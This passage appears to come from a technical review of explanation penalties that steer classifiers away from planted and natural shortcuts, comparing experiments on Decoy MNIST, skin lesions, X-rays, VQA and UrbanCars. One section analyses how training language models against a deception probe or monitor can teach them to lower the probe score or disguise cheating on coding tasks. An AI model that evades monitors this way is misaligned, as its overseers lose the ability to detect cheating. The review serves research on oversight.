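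Good coverage is hard to achieve when many features are irrelevant. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that has D irrelevant features, each equal to the correct answer, and one relevant feature that equals the answer plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent random noise to the irrelevant features. The fitted model gives each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant one a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10 and ten irrelevant features, half the total weight is on the irrelevant features. With 90, their share rises to 90 per cent, because the added noise averages out across the copies. The pixels of a large irrelevant patch create much the same problem. Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining changed inputs with the original gradient penalty.

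Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to a region around each example. They replace the second term of the loss with

λ max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, taken over all changes ξ smaller than ε,

where m is the mask and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In words, the penalty is the largest gradient on the marked features that occurs anywhere within a distance ε. For the stretched cubic, even an ε of 0.1 is enough to find a slope of about 5.4. The ramp is flat for a quarter of the interval at each end, so it still escapes until ε exceeds ¼. To rule out every function of this kind for a feature that jumps from 0 to 1, the regions around the two values have to meet in the middle.

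When the regions are large enough and the slope along the marked features never exceeds δ*, moving those features by a distance ε changes the output by at most δ*ε. This follows from the mean value theorem, which says that the average slope between two points equals the actual slope somewhere between them. Ghitu and colleagues derive a weaker limit, δ*ε(1 + ε/2), from the claim that a limit on the gradient also limits the second derivative. That isn't true in general. For example, the slope of sin(100x)/100 never exceeds 1, but its second derivative reaches 100. Their limit still holds because it is larger than δ*ε.

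Finding the largest gradient exactly is impractical for complex networks, so Ghitu and colleagues offer three approximations. The first samples random changes and takes the largest gradient found. The second searches step by step for a change that produces a large gradient. Both can underestimate the maximum, leaving some places where a model could use the shortcut without penalty. The third calculates a range that must contain every possible gradient. This overestimates the maximum, so keeping the estimate small guarantees that the true maximum is small too, but the estimate becomes too loose to be useful on large networks. They did not report results with the third method for ResNet-18, an image classifier, or BERT, a language model, both far smaller than current language models.

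Even an exact calculation would cover only the marked features. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when data contain several shortcuts, suppressing some can make a model rely more on the others. A pneumonia model that could no longer use the asthma entry might also recover much of the same information from other entries, such as an inhaler prescription.

### Three routes from a detector to the weights

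The input gradient is a function of the model's weights, so training can differentiate it with respect to the weights and find the small change to them that reduces the explanation penalty fastest. The mask is fixed before training starts, but the penalty is recalculated from the current model at every step.

A developer can use a probe in the same way. The probe computes w·h + b from the activations h and converts the result into a probability of deception, which the developer adds to the loss. By the chain rule, the resulting update is the derivative of the probe's output with respect to h, multiplied by the derivative of h with respect to the model's weights. The first factor always points along w, so each update contains exact information about how to move the activations to lower the score. If the layer has 4,000 activations, the score depends on one direction and not on the other 3,999.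 The model can lower the score by moving its activations along w, whether or not this changes its behaviour. Training through a probe is therefore the closest equivalent of an explanation penalty, though the probe's weights come from earlier examples and may no longer fit the model.

Reinforcement learning uses the detector's verdict differently. The model writes a text y with probability π(y), and the developer gives it a reward R(y), which may include a deduction if a monitor flags the text. The average reward is

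J = Σ π(y)R(y),

where the sum covers every possible text. Once a text is written, its reward is just a number. Differentiating with respect to the model's weights gives

∇J = Σ R(y)∇π(y) = Σ π(y)R(y)∇log π(y).

The last step uses the identity ∇π = π∇log π. In practice, the developer estimates this sum from texts that the model has sampled, which is called policy-gradient training. The sum contains no derivative of R, so every update would stay the same if the developer replaced the monitor with a list of the scores it would give.

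When the detector is a probe on the model being trained, the reward also depends on the model's weights, because they determine the activations. The full derivative therefore contains an extra term, Σ π(y)∇R(y). Policy-gradient training leaves this term out by treating each reward as a constant. A developer can therefore use the same probe with or without passing a gradient through it.

Training still pushes the model to evade the detector when that gradient is left out. Suppose a coding model has one adjustable score for each of three behaviours and converts the scores into probabilities. The policy gradient for each score is then the behaviour's probability multiplied by the difference between its reward and the average reward. At the start, the model works honestly 90 per cent of the time, cheats openly 9 per cent of the time and disguises its cheating 1 per cent of the time. The reward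 is 0 for honest work, −1 for open cheating after the monitor's deduction, and 0.8 for disguised cheating.

The average reward is −0.082. The gradient is about 0.074 for honest work, −0.083 for open cheating and 0.009 for disguised cheating, so training at first mostly replaces open cheating with honest work. But suppose open cheating has disappeared and the model works honestly 99 per cent of the time. The average reward is now 0.008, which is more than the reward for honest work. The gradient for honest work therefore becomes negative, and disguised cheating begins to replace honest work. This is the pattern Mowshowitz expects. The monitor only gave a better score to disguised cheats that the model had already produced, without supplying any information about how to disguise them.

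A reward can reinforce a disguise only after the model has sampled it. If the model would produce a certain disguise once in a billion attempts and training includes a million, the disguise will probably never appear. This protection is limited, since a partial disguise may earn a partial reward and make a fuller disguise more likely. Differentiating through a probe does not require the model to sample the disguise first, because the derivative can lead towards activations that the model has never produced.

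A KL penalty can also limit the shift. If training maximises the reward R minus τ times the KL penalty, the optimal model gives each behaviour a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(R/τ). The example started with one disguised cheat for every 90 honest answers. With τ at 0.8, this rises to about 3 for every 100. With τ at 0.1, disguised cheats outnumber honest answers by about 33 to 1. The KL penalty does roughly what smoothness does for a classifier. It penalises the model for moving far towards the disguise, but it doesn't help anyone detect it.

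A developer can also run the detector over a fixed set of texts before training and use its outputs as labels. In the simplest version, the developer discards the flagged texts and trains the model to imitate the rest. If 10,000 answers included 99 detectable cheats and one hidden one, 9,901 would remain, including the hidden cheat. Because the texts are fixed, the model can't be rewarded during training for finding a new way to hide a cheat. Selection still happens, but before training, when the developer filters the texts.

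If the developer trains the model to prefer accepted texts to rejected ones, the labels can themselves create a shortcut. For example, if the detector mostly reacts to the word "skip", the easiest difference for the model to learn may be whether a text contains that word. The model could then stop using the word without learning anything about cheating.

A fixed dataset gives protection only while it stays fixed. Many developers would want to generate new texts with the improved model, run the detector over them and train again. Cheats that the detector missed in one round would then influence what the model writes in the next, so selection would work much as it does with a reward, but more slowly.

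## Experiments on classifiers with a known shortcut

Researchers can most easily study whether a classifier learns the intended rule or a disguised shortcut when they have planted the shortcut in the data themselves. The best-known example is Decoy MNIST, which Ross and colleagues made from MNIST, a standard set of small grey-scale images of handwritten digits. They put a 4-by-4-pixel grey patch in a randomly chosen corner of every image. In the training images, the brightness of the patch was 255 − 25y, where y is the digit, so the patch had a brightness of 180 for every 3 and a darker 80 for every 7. In the test images, the brightness was random.

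On ordinary MNIST, Ross and colleagues' small network classified 98 per cent of the training images and 96 per cent of the test images correctly. With the patches added, training accuracy rose to 99.6 per cent and test accuracy fell to 55 per cent. The network misclassified one 7 as a 3, for example, because of the patch in the corner. It still made some use of the digits, since a network that used only the patches would have been right about 10 per cent of the time. Ross and colleagues then marked the patches as irrelevant in the training images and applied the explanation penalty. Test accuracy returned to its level on ordinary MNIST, although the patches were still there.

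Iris-Cancer, another of their datasets, contains tabular data instead of images. Each of its 100 records combines four measurements of an iris flower with 30 measurements of a breast tumour, and each iris species always appears with the same diagnosis. The network averaged 92 per cent accuracy over 350 random train-test splits. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test records, the average fell to 81 per cent. Networks trained with a penalty on the flower measurements had almost exactly the same accuracy whether or not the test records included them.

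A developer who knew about the patches or the flowers could have deleted them from the data. The experiments are still useful because the researchers knew the right rule and could tell whether the penalty had led the network to learn it.

The method worked with few annotations on the small coloured images from the last section. To switch the networks from the corner rule to the top-row rule, the researchers had to mark the corners in about 1,000 images, or 5 per cent of the dataset. But 50 marked images were enough if they appeared in every batch, the group of images that training uses for one update. A random batch of 256 images would include about 13 of the 1,000 marked images but, on average, fewer than one of the 50. How often training applied the penalty probably mattered more than how many different images it covered.

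The penalty could also make up for a lack of data. When Ross and colleagues marked every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95 per cent accuracy with fewer than 100 training images. Without a penalty, it needed almost 10,000.

### Searching for a shortcut that nobody has named

Ross and colleagues devised a search called find-another-explanation for developers who haven't noticed the shortcut and so can't mark the features it uses. They first train a network without a penalty and compute its input gradients on all the training data. They then mark the features with the largest gradients, often those that reach at least 0.67 of the maximum, and train a second network with a penalty on the marked features. The third network gets a penalty on the features that either of the first two relied on most, and the search continues this way until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.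 An expert then inspects the networks and chooses the one with the best reasons.

On Decoy MNIST, one round of marking restored test accuracy to the ordinary level. On Iris-Cancer, the first network relied heavily on the flower data, and the later networks had lower training accuracy but higher test accuracy. The researchers also tried the search on messages from two online discussion groups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The words the networks relied on changed from round to round and training accuracy mostly stayed high, but test accuracy was unstable.

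Ross and colleagues give no reason why some explanations pointed to the patches again by the last round on Decoy MNIST. By then the search had probably penalised many digit pixels too, so the network no longer had an unpenalised alternative. The cut-off may also have left parts of the patches unmarked, because it selects only the largest gradients.

A developer using this search on real data wouldn't know which round had found the intended rule. On Iris-Cancer, a developer who chose by training accuracy would have picked the worst network, and nobody can build a shifted test set for a shortcut they haven't identified. The choice therefore depends on how well the expert reads the explanations.

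### Planted patches in later studies

Several groups have since repeated the patch experiment with other networks and methods. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, replaced the input gradient with contextual decomposition, which splits each layer's output into a part that comes from a chosen group of pixels and a remainder. The final score for each answer is β + γ, where β is the contribution of the chosen pixels and γ is the remainder. The penalty grows as β moves away from a target, which is zero for a shortcut. Unlike a single gradient, β includes the joint effect of many pixels, and training can reduce it without computing second derivatives.

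In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) tried changing the data instead. They added copies of the training images with random values in place of the patch, which made the patch a poor predictor of the answer. In *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) compared six methods, including these and one that penalises influence functions, which estimate how training examples affect a prediction. Both groups used a version of the test with pictures of clothing, which are harder to classify than digits.

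The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on test images with random patches.

| Images | Study | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ross and colleagues | 55 | about 96 | none tested |
| Digits | Rieger and colleagues | 60.1 | 99.0 | 97.8 (averaged gradients) |
| Digits | Friedrich and colleagues | 78.9 | 98.8 | 99.1 (influence functions) |
| Digits | Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9 | 92.2 | 97.0 (gradients over a region) |
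| Clothing | Schramowski and colleagues | 48 | 85 | 85 (changed copies) |
| Clothing | Friedrich and colleagues | 58.3 | 89.4 | 87.7 (changed copies) |

The gradient penalty raised accuracy by at least about 20 points every time, so the original result holds up well. But the task is an easy case, as Rieger and colleagues point out, because the patch is always in a corner and never overlaps the digit.

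Besides accuracy, Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the patch each explanation method highlighted. With the gradient penalty on Decoy MNIST, the share of the patch's area highlighted by input gradients fell from 23 per cent to zero. The share fell only from 39 to 13 per cent for Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse saliency map from one of a network's last layers, and from 60 to 32 per cent for LIME. The researchers call this overfitting to the explanation used in training. But the network was as accurate with random patches as a network that had never seen a patch, so it can't have relied on the patches much, and some of LIME's highlighting was probably wrong.

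HINT rewards a network for relying on the relevant parts of an image but doesn't require it to ignore the rest. It raised accuracy on Decoy MNIST from 78.9 to 96.6 per cent, but Grad-CAM, the explanation that HINT trains on, highlighted 47 per cent of the decoy patch, more than before. On the clothing images, HINT didn't improve accuracy.

As a control, Friedrich and colleagues marked a small rectangle that covered neither the patch nor the digit. A method that depends on correct marks should gain almost nothing from this. The gradient penalty gained 3 points on Decoy MNIST, compared with 20 when the marks were correct. Contextual decomposition gained 18 points with either correct or incorrect marks, so the information in the marks cannot explain its success on that dataset.

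In most of these experiments, the penalty applied from the start of training. Friedrich and colleagues also tried adding it after 50 passes through the data, when the network already relied on the patches. Four of the six methods still restored test accuracy, though with the gradient penalty it dropped sharply first. Contextual decomposition and influence functions failed. A developer who finds a fault in a finished model would also be adding the penalty late, so the choice of method may matter more in that case than the first results suggest.

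### Shortcuts that came with the data

Rieger and colleagues also studied a shortcut that occurred naturally in a public archive of skin images. Coloured patches such as plasters appear next to about half of the benign lesions and none of the malignant ones. They used 19,372 benign and 2,282 malignant images, and marked the patches automatically with a program that divided each image into regions and selected those whose colour differed clearly from light skin. They then retrained the last layers of a large image classifier while penalising any contribution from the patches to its predictions.

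AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen benign one. On test images without patches, the AUC was 0.87 for classifiers trained without the penalty and 0.89 for those trained with it. A network trained only on images without patches scored 0.88. The improvement from the penalty was small, though larger than the variation between runs. This test may understate the benefit, because the data contained no malignant lesion with a patch beside it. A classifier that treats patches as a sign of health would make its most dangerous mistakes on such images.

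In the same experiment, the gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75. Rieger and colleagues concluded that it interferes with learning the relevant features. However, the penalty used so much memory that they had to train in batches of 16 and couldn't try a wide range of settings, so the low score may be partly due to poor tuning.

Friedrich and colleagues found that none of the six methods improved accuracy on a later collection from the same archive. The best only matched the 88.4 per cent of a network trained without a penalty. A penalty based on Grad-CAM reached that figure while cutting the share of the patch area that Grad-CAM highlighted from 35 per cent to 1 per cent. It also reduced the areas that input gradients and LIME highlighted by more than 40 per cent each. The researchers take this as evidence that the method improved the network's reasons. But they had removed every image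 with a patch from the test set, so accuracy did not directly measure how the network would respond to patches.

The sugar-beet study by Schramowski and colleagues gives better evidence about behaviour. They photographed discs of healthy and fungus-infected leaves on agar gel, using a camera that recorded many wavelengths, including some outside the visible range. A network trained on the resulting 2,410 images separated healthy from infected leaves with 99 per cent accuracy, averaged over the two classes. This seemed suspiciously good, since only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

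Grad-CAM showed that for infected leaves the network was using the agar, even when spots were visible on the leaf. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones. A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf as irrelevant. They applied the gradient penalty to one of the network's last layers instead of the pixels. After this training, the saliency maps highlighted only the leaf, and for infected samples they often highlighted the spots. Accuracy on the original kind of image fell to 95 per cent.

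The researchers had no images without the shortcut, so they made some by replacing the agar background of each test image with a uniform value. When they used the average background value, the original network was 81 per cent accurate and the corrected one 87 per cent. When they used the average value of whole images, the original network did no better than guessing, at 50 per cent, and the corrected one reached 82 per cent. The corrected network did better both times, but the size of the improvement depended heavily on the replacement value.

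### Accuracy in the worst group

Average accuracy can hide a network's reliance on a shortcut if the cases where the shortcut fails are rare. Ghitu and colleagues therefore divided their test data into groups, such as benign lesions with patches, benign lesions without patches and malignant lesions, and reported the accuracy in the group where a network did worst. They compared the original gradient penalty, Heo and colleagues' combination of changed inputs and a gradient penalty, and their own penalty, which covers a region around each example. The table shows the results in per cent.

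| Data | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Changed inputs and gradient penalty | Best region penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits with a planted patch | 22.4 | 85.4 | 88.1 | 94.7 |
| Skin images with a planted patch | 48.4 | 68.3 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Film reviews with a planted word | 0.1 | 64.7 | not tested | 83.0 |
| Skin images with their own patches | 51.7 | 63.0 | 70.9 | 78.2 |
| Plant images | 52.5 | 64.8 | 76.0 | 82.3 |

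The film reviews show the most extreme reliance on a shortcut. The researchers put "spielberg" at the start of every positive training review and "jonah" at the start of every negative one. In the test reviews, they inserted one of the two words at random. Without a penalty, the language model BERT relied on the inserted word so consistently that it misclassified almost every review in the group where it did worst. Because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can, the researchers penalised gradients with respect to the numbers that BERT uses to represent each word. For the region penalty, they also replaced the marked words with others from a list of known shortcuts.

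On the skin images with their own patches, the original gradient penalty helped the worst group but cut average accuracy from 82.0 to 72.5 per cent. Ghitu and colleagues found that the network had become insensitive to the lesions as well as the patches. Heo and colleagues had seen the same smoothing effect on digits. The region penalty avoided this trade-off and reached an average accuracy of 87.3 per cent.

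The last column somewhat overstates how well any one approximation works, since it shows the best of three for each dataset. The one that calculates a guaranteed range did best on three datasets. Random sampling did best on the skin images with their own patches, but on the plant images its average accuracy was lower than with no penalty. Some results varied widely between runs. On the film reviews, the standard deviation in the worst group was about 12 points for the best method and 20 for the gradient penalty.

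Ghitu and colleagues' sixth dataset consisted of photographs in which people had identified the irrelevant regions. They scored each network by comparing its sensitivity to the object with its sensitivity to those regions. The score rose from 48.5 with no penalty to 68.5 with the best region penalty, but accuracy was 99.1 per cent in both cases, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

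### Conditions the successes share

Nearly all the clear successes in these experiments met four conditions:

- Someone could name the shortcut before training.
- A person or a program could mark it in the training examples.
- An honest rule earned about the same accuracy as the shortcut.
- A shifted test set measured behaviour without consulting the explanation.

The search on Decoy MNIST used neither of the first two, but the researchers could tell that it had succeeded because they had planted the patches themselves. On real data, a penalty can leave in place a shortcut that nobody has identified. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the patches in their skin images, the saliency maps highlighted dark corners that the researchers had not known were in some of the photographs. They could have marked those corners next, but only because they looked at the maps and knew that dark corners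 have nothing to do with cancer.

Training a network to ignore a named feature may also miss other features that stand in for it. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on American court records to predict who would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the network wrongly classed 47 per cent of black defendants and 22 per cent of white defendants as high risk. Hiding race from the network barely changed these rates, which became 44 and 23 per cent, because other entries, such as age, differ between the two groups. Training the network to give race more importance lowered the rates to 39 and 20 per cent without reducing accuracy.

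Marking can take little work when the shortcut has a clear location. On the decoy images, the gradient penalty needed marks on only a few dozen of the 60,000 training images. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) reports that a small number of rough boxes around objects can also reduce reliance on misleading features. In tests by Ghitu and colleagues, marks that were too large did the most harm, because they also penalised relevant features, while marks that were too small did little. Friedrich and colleagues similarly found that halving each mark made little difference to four of the six methods on Decoy MNIST. However, the penalty based on Grad-CAM improved accuracy only about half as much as it did with full marks. Training on changed copies of the images improved it about a third as much, because the copies still contained the other half of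 the patch.

Some shortcuts can't be marked separately from the object. Rieger and colleagues trained a classifier on images in which each digit had its own colour, so the pixels that showed the shape also carried the shortcut, and then tested it on images with the colours inverted. Accuracy was 0.2 per cent both with no penalty and with the gradient penalty, and a penalty on averaged gradients raised it only to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. Contextual decomposition did better because it let the researchers penalise the contribution of single pixels, which show only colour, without penalising the groups of pixels that show shape. Accuracy still reached only 31 per cent, even though the researchers knew exactly what the shortcut was and could have removed it by converting the images to grey.

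In the sugar-beet study, the penalty did not work reliably when the intended rule was harder to learn. Schramowski and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary colour versions of their leaf images, which lack the additional wavelengths. They tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background in every run. The corrected network for the full data had relied mainly on the missing wavelengths. The same biologist had marked the same background for both networks, so the penalty probably failed because the leaf tissue in the colour images contained too little information to replace the agar.

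Correcting a classifier's reliance on a shortcut can lower its test accuracy if the test set contains the same shortcut. Schramowski and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs, in which only the horse pictures had a text label in the corner. After they penalised the network for using the text, the saliency maps no longer highlighted it, and test accuracy fell from 78 to 73 per cent. If the horse pictures in the test set had the same text, the network had lost a feature that helped on that test. We can't tell from these two figures whether it would do better on horses without the text.

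Saliency maps are a tempting substitute for testing behaviour because people find them persuasive. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 participants a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Participants came to trust that it had learned the right rule if they saw no explanations or correct ones, but not if the explanations highlighted the wrong pixels. An explanation penalty makes the maps look right, so it could lead people to trust a classifier whose behaviour had not changed.

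Choosing the penalty weight raises the same difficulty because, as Ross and colleagues warn, validation data that contain the shortcut can't guide the choice. Rieger and colleagues chose the weight for their digit experiments by accuracy on a validation set, which is reliable only if the shortcut fails on that set. Schramowski and colleagues chose a weight of 20 for the leaf network by looking at the saliency maps. Because they selected the network for its maps, good maps were no longer independent evidence that the correction had worked. That evidence has to come from the test images with replaced backgrounds.

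## Experiments in which explanations and behaviour came apart

Few researchers who credit explanation penalties with better behaviour checked, as Friedrich and colleagues did, whether wrong marks would work as well. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this control on visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about a picture.

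Visual question answering (VQA) models often guess from the question without using the picture. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this by changing how common each answer is between training and test. For yes/no questions, "no" is more common in the training set and "yes" in the test set, so a model that has learned to favour "no" does badly. Shrestha and colleagues studied two methods that train a model to rely on the parts of a picture that people consider relevant. Both measure reliance by the gradient of an answer's probability with respect to a region's features. HINT penalises the model when its ranking of the regions differs from the human ranking. Self-critical reasoning (SCR) penalises it when the correct answer depends more on an unimportant region than on an important one. Both methods had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points.

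For the control, the researchers replaced each human importance score s with 1 − s, which rewarded the model for relying on the regions people had considered least relevant. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Regions the model learned to rely on | HINT | SCR |
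|---|---|---|
| No such training | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between training on relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant. Models trained on relevant regions and models trained on wrong ones were both right or both wrong on about 90 per cent of the test questions. This agreement is less surprising given that models trained on relevant regions agreed with the original model on about 85 per cent.

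Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, where the extra penalty stopped the model from fitting its training data so closely. HINT lowered training accuracy from 84.0 to 73.9 per cent, and SCR lowered it to 75.9. The model relied less on which answers were common in training, which helped because the test set had different common answers. On VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and validation, both methods lowered validation accuracy from 64.4 to 61.3 per cent.

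The researchers then tested this account with a penalty that used no marks and pushed the model's score for every answer, right or wrong, towards zero. Applied to just 1 per cent of the training data, it raised test accuracy to 48.9 per cent. The results by question type also fit this account. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41 to 65 per cent with relevant regions, and to 67 per cent with fixed random regions. Accuracy on questions with numerical answers, which depend heavily on looking at the picture, stayed between 11 and 14 per cent for every method.

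The human marks did affect the explanations. HINT's explanations agreed best with the human ranking when it had trained on that ranking, but the agreement was still weak. The region that mattered most to the model was one of the three most relevant regions for only 30 per cent of HINT's correct answers and 20 per cent of SCR's. The experiment therefore shows that higher accuracy is poor evidence of a corrected explanation. It can't show how much a fully corrected explanation would help, because neither method produced one.

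Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, think the usual tests are unfair to visual grounding methods. VQA models often work from features that an earlier system extracted from the picture, and these features frequently misrepresent what is there. Training a model to rely on the region showing a dog can't help if the features for that region don't represent the dog. Reich and Schultz found that the methods could be much more effective once they corrected this problem. This is a reason to keep developing the methods, but the original gains came from the uncorrected tests, where random regions worked just as well.

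### Saliency maps and accuracy on X-rays

If a bad saliency map is a symptom of a shortcut, classifiers with better maps should also do better on a shifted test set. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, started out believing this and tested it with masks that showed which part of each image was relevant. They compared the original gradient penalty with several other ways of using the masks:

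- GradMask penalises the gradient of the difference between the scores for the two answers, outside the mask.
- ActDiff makes a copy of each image with the pixels outside the mask shuffled, and penalises any difference between the network's activations on the image and on the copy.
- An adversarial method trains a second network to tell these two sets of activations apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.
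- As a control, the researchers trained a classifier only on the shuffled copies, with no penalty.

To score a map, they selected as many of its most highlighted pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both the selection and the mask by the number in either or both. A perfect match scores 1.

The first experiment used artificial images that contained one or two crosses. A small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer in training, but its position meant the opposite in the test images. An ordinary classifier learned to rely on the box and had an AUC of 0, so it ranked the test images exactly the wrong way round. All four penalties moved the maps away from the box and improved generalisation, and runs with better maps tended to have better AUCs. The exception was the control, which generalised well because it had never seen the box in training. Its maps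 still highlighted the box, so a developer who trusted them would have rejected a good classifier.

The relationship disappeared on real X-rays. In one task, the classifier had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two collections. One collection supplied 90 per cent of the patients with the condition in training, and the other supplied 90 per cent in testing. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the picture, where the collections visibly differed. The other task was to detect pneumonia, with a similar reversal between X-rays taken from the front and from the back. Its masks were boxes around the signs of disease. In the table, overlap is the score for maps based on input gradients, and an AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing.

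| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Original gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, GradMask produced the best maps but did no better than guessing, while ActDiff had the best AUC and slightly worse maps than the ordinary classifier. On the heart images, the classifier trained on shuffled copies did best, though its maps were no better than the ordinary classifier's. GradMask also improved the maps when there was nothing to correct. In a version of the heart data with no link between collection and disease, it raised the overlap from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC rose only from 0.93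 to 0.94.

Viviano and colleagues suggest that a network can build a feature detector from pixels inside the mask and then respond to similar patterns outside it. A shortcut may also lie inside the mask or have no particular location. The pneumonia data probably contain the last kind, because the direction of the X-ray changes how the whole chest looks, including the part inside the box.

The original penalty may have performed poorly simply because it was too weak. Viviano and colleagues tried weights only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000. On pneumonia, the penalty changed the AUC and the overlap by just 0.01 each, which fits this explanation. However, the two weights aren't directly comparable because the images and networks differ, and a weight in the lower range was enough on the artificial images. Viviano and colleagues also caution that they used small medical datasets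 with unusually large shifts. GradMask's result on pneumonia still holds, since it doesn't depend on the strength of the original penalty. It is the clearest case in which training improved the maps and left the classifier useless.

### The right object and the wrong property

A saliency map shows which parts of an image influence a network's output, but a single location can contain both the relevant feature and the shortcut, as in Rieger and colleagues' coloured digits. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, examined the maps of a classifier trained on such digits. The classifier labelled every training image correctly but only 23 per cent of test images. When it mistook a zero for a nine, the zero had the colour that nines had in training. The map highlighted the zero, which was the right region, but did not reveal the role of colour.

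They built a harder dataset, CLEVR-Hans3, from computer-generated scenes of simple objects. Scenes in one class contain a large cube and a large cylinder, and in the training images the cube is always grey. Scenes in another class contain a small metal cube and a small sphere, and in training the sphere is always metal. A third class has no shortcut. The validation images keep the shortcuts, but in the test images the large cube can have any colour and the small sphere can be rubber.

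An ordinary image classifier was 99.6 per cent accurate on the validation images and 70.3 per cent on the test images. The researchers then penalised the difference between its saliency maps and the true outlines of the relevant objects. The new maps clearly picked out the right objects, but test accuracy rose only to 70.8 per cent. The penalty could not discourage the use of colour, because a network that recognises the cube by its grey colour can produce the same map as one that recognises it by its shape and size. On a larger version of the dataset with seven classes, the same correction raised test accuracy from 84.5 to 89.3 per cent, so correcting the maps can help even when the shortcut and the object share the same pixels.

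Stammer and colleagues had more success by changing what the explanation described. The first part of their model turns the picture into a list of objects with their shape, size, colour and material, and the second part classifies the scene from this list. An explanation can then attribute the classification to the entry "grey" instead of to a patch of pixels. Accuracy on the CLEVR-Hans3 test images rose from 81.7 to 91.3 per cent after the researchers penalised explanations that departed from the true class rules.

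That feedback gave the model the complete rule for each class, which a developer could rarely write down. The researchers also tried the instruction never to use the colour grey, which a developer could plausibly give after noticing the fault. Accuracy on the class with the grey cube rose from 53 to 84 per cent, but average accuracy over the three classes rose only from 81.7 to 83.3 per cent. Accuracy on the other two classes must have fallen, from an average of about 96 per cent to about 83. Results varied by several points between runs, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

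### Removing one shortcut among several

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, studied what happens to other shortcuts when training suppresses one. In their UrbanCars dataset, a classifier has to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture shows a car against a city or country background, such as an alley or a forest road, and beside a city or country object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other, so both mislead in only 0.25 per cent of the pictures. That is about 20 pictures, since the training set has 8,000 according to the paper's supplement.

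One of the methods they tested discards training images until a labelled shortcut no longer predicts the answer. The researchers gave it labels for the background, the object or both. The version with both is the control, since it shows how well the method works when every shortcut is labelled. The table gives accuracy in per cent, calculated from the gaps that Li and colleagues report. The "usual mix" is test data with the same proportions as the training set.

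| Labels used | Usual mix | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | 92.6 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | 93.1 | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Both | 71.1 | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

With labels for the object alone, the classifier made almost no mistakes when the object was misleading, but its accuracy when the background was misleading fell from 82 to 33 per cent. With both labels, the differences between the columns nearly vanished, but the method had to discard most of the data, which was a serious drawback. Another method, called DI, used both labels and kept 89 per cent accuracy on the usual mix, with no column more than about 2 points lower.

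These methods rebalance the data and do not penalise explanations, so they are only indirect evidence about explanation penalties. However, Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for explanation penalties.

Methods that try to infer the shortcuts have the same problem. Several of them train an ordinary classifier briefly and treat whatever it learns first as the shortcut. On UrbanCars, a classifier's predictions matched the background in 83 per cent of validation images after one pass through the data and 71 per cent after two, while their match with the object rose from 61 to about 71 per cent. The JTT method reduced reliance on the background when it used the classifier from the first pass, but did worse than ordinary training when the object was misleading. Using the classifier from the second pass had the opposite effect.

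Li and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters, and adding such a watermark to every test picture cut a standard classifier's accuracy from 76 to 49 per cent. Training on pictures redrawn in other artistic styles reduced reliance on texture but increased reliance on the watermark. After this training, adding a watermark raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 in the standard classifier. The researchers think the redrawing left the watermark visible, or made it stand out more.

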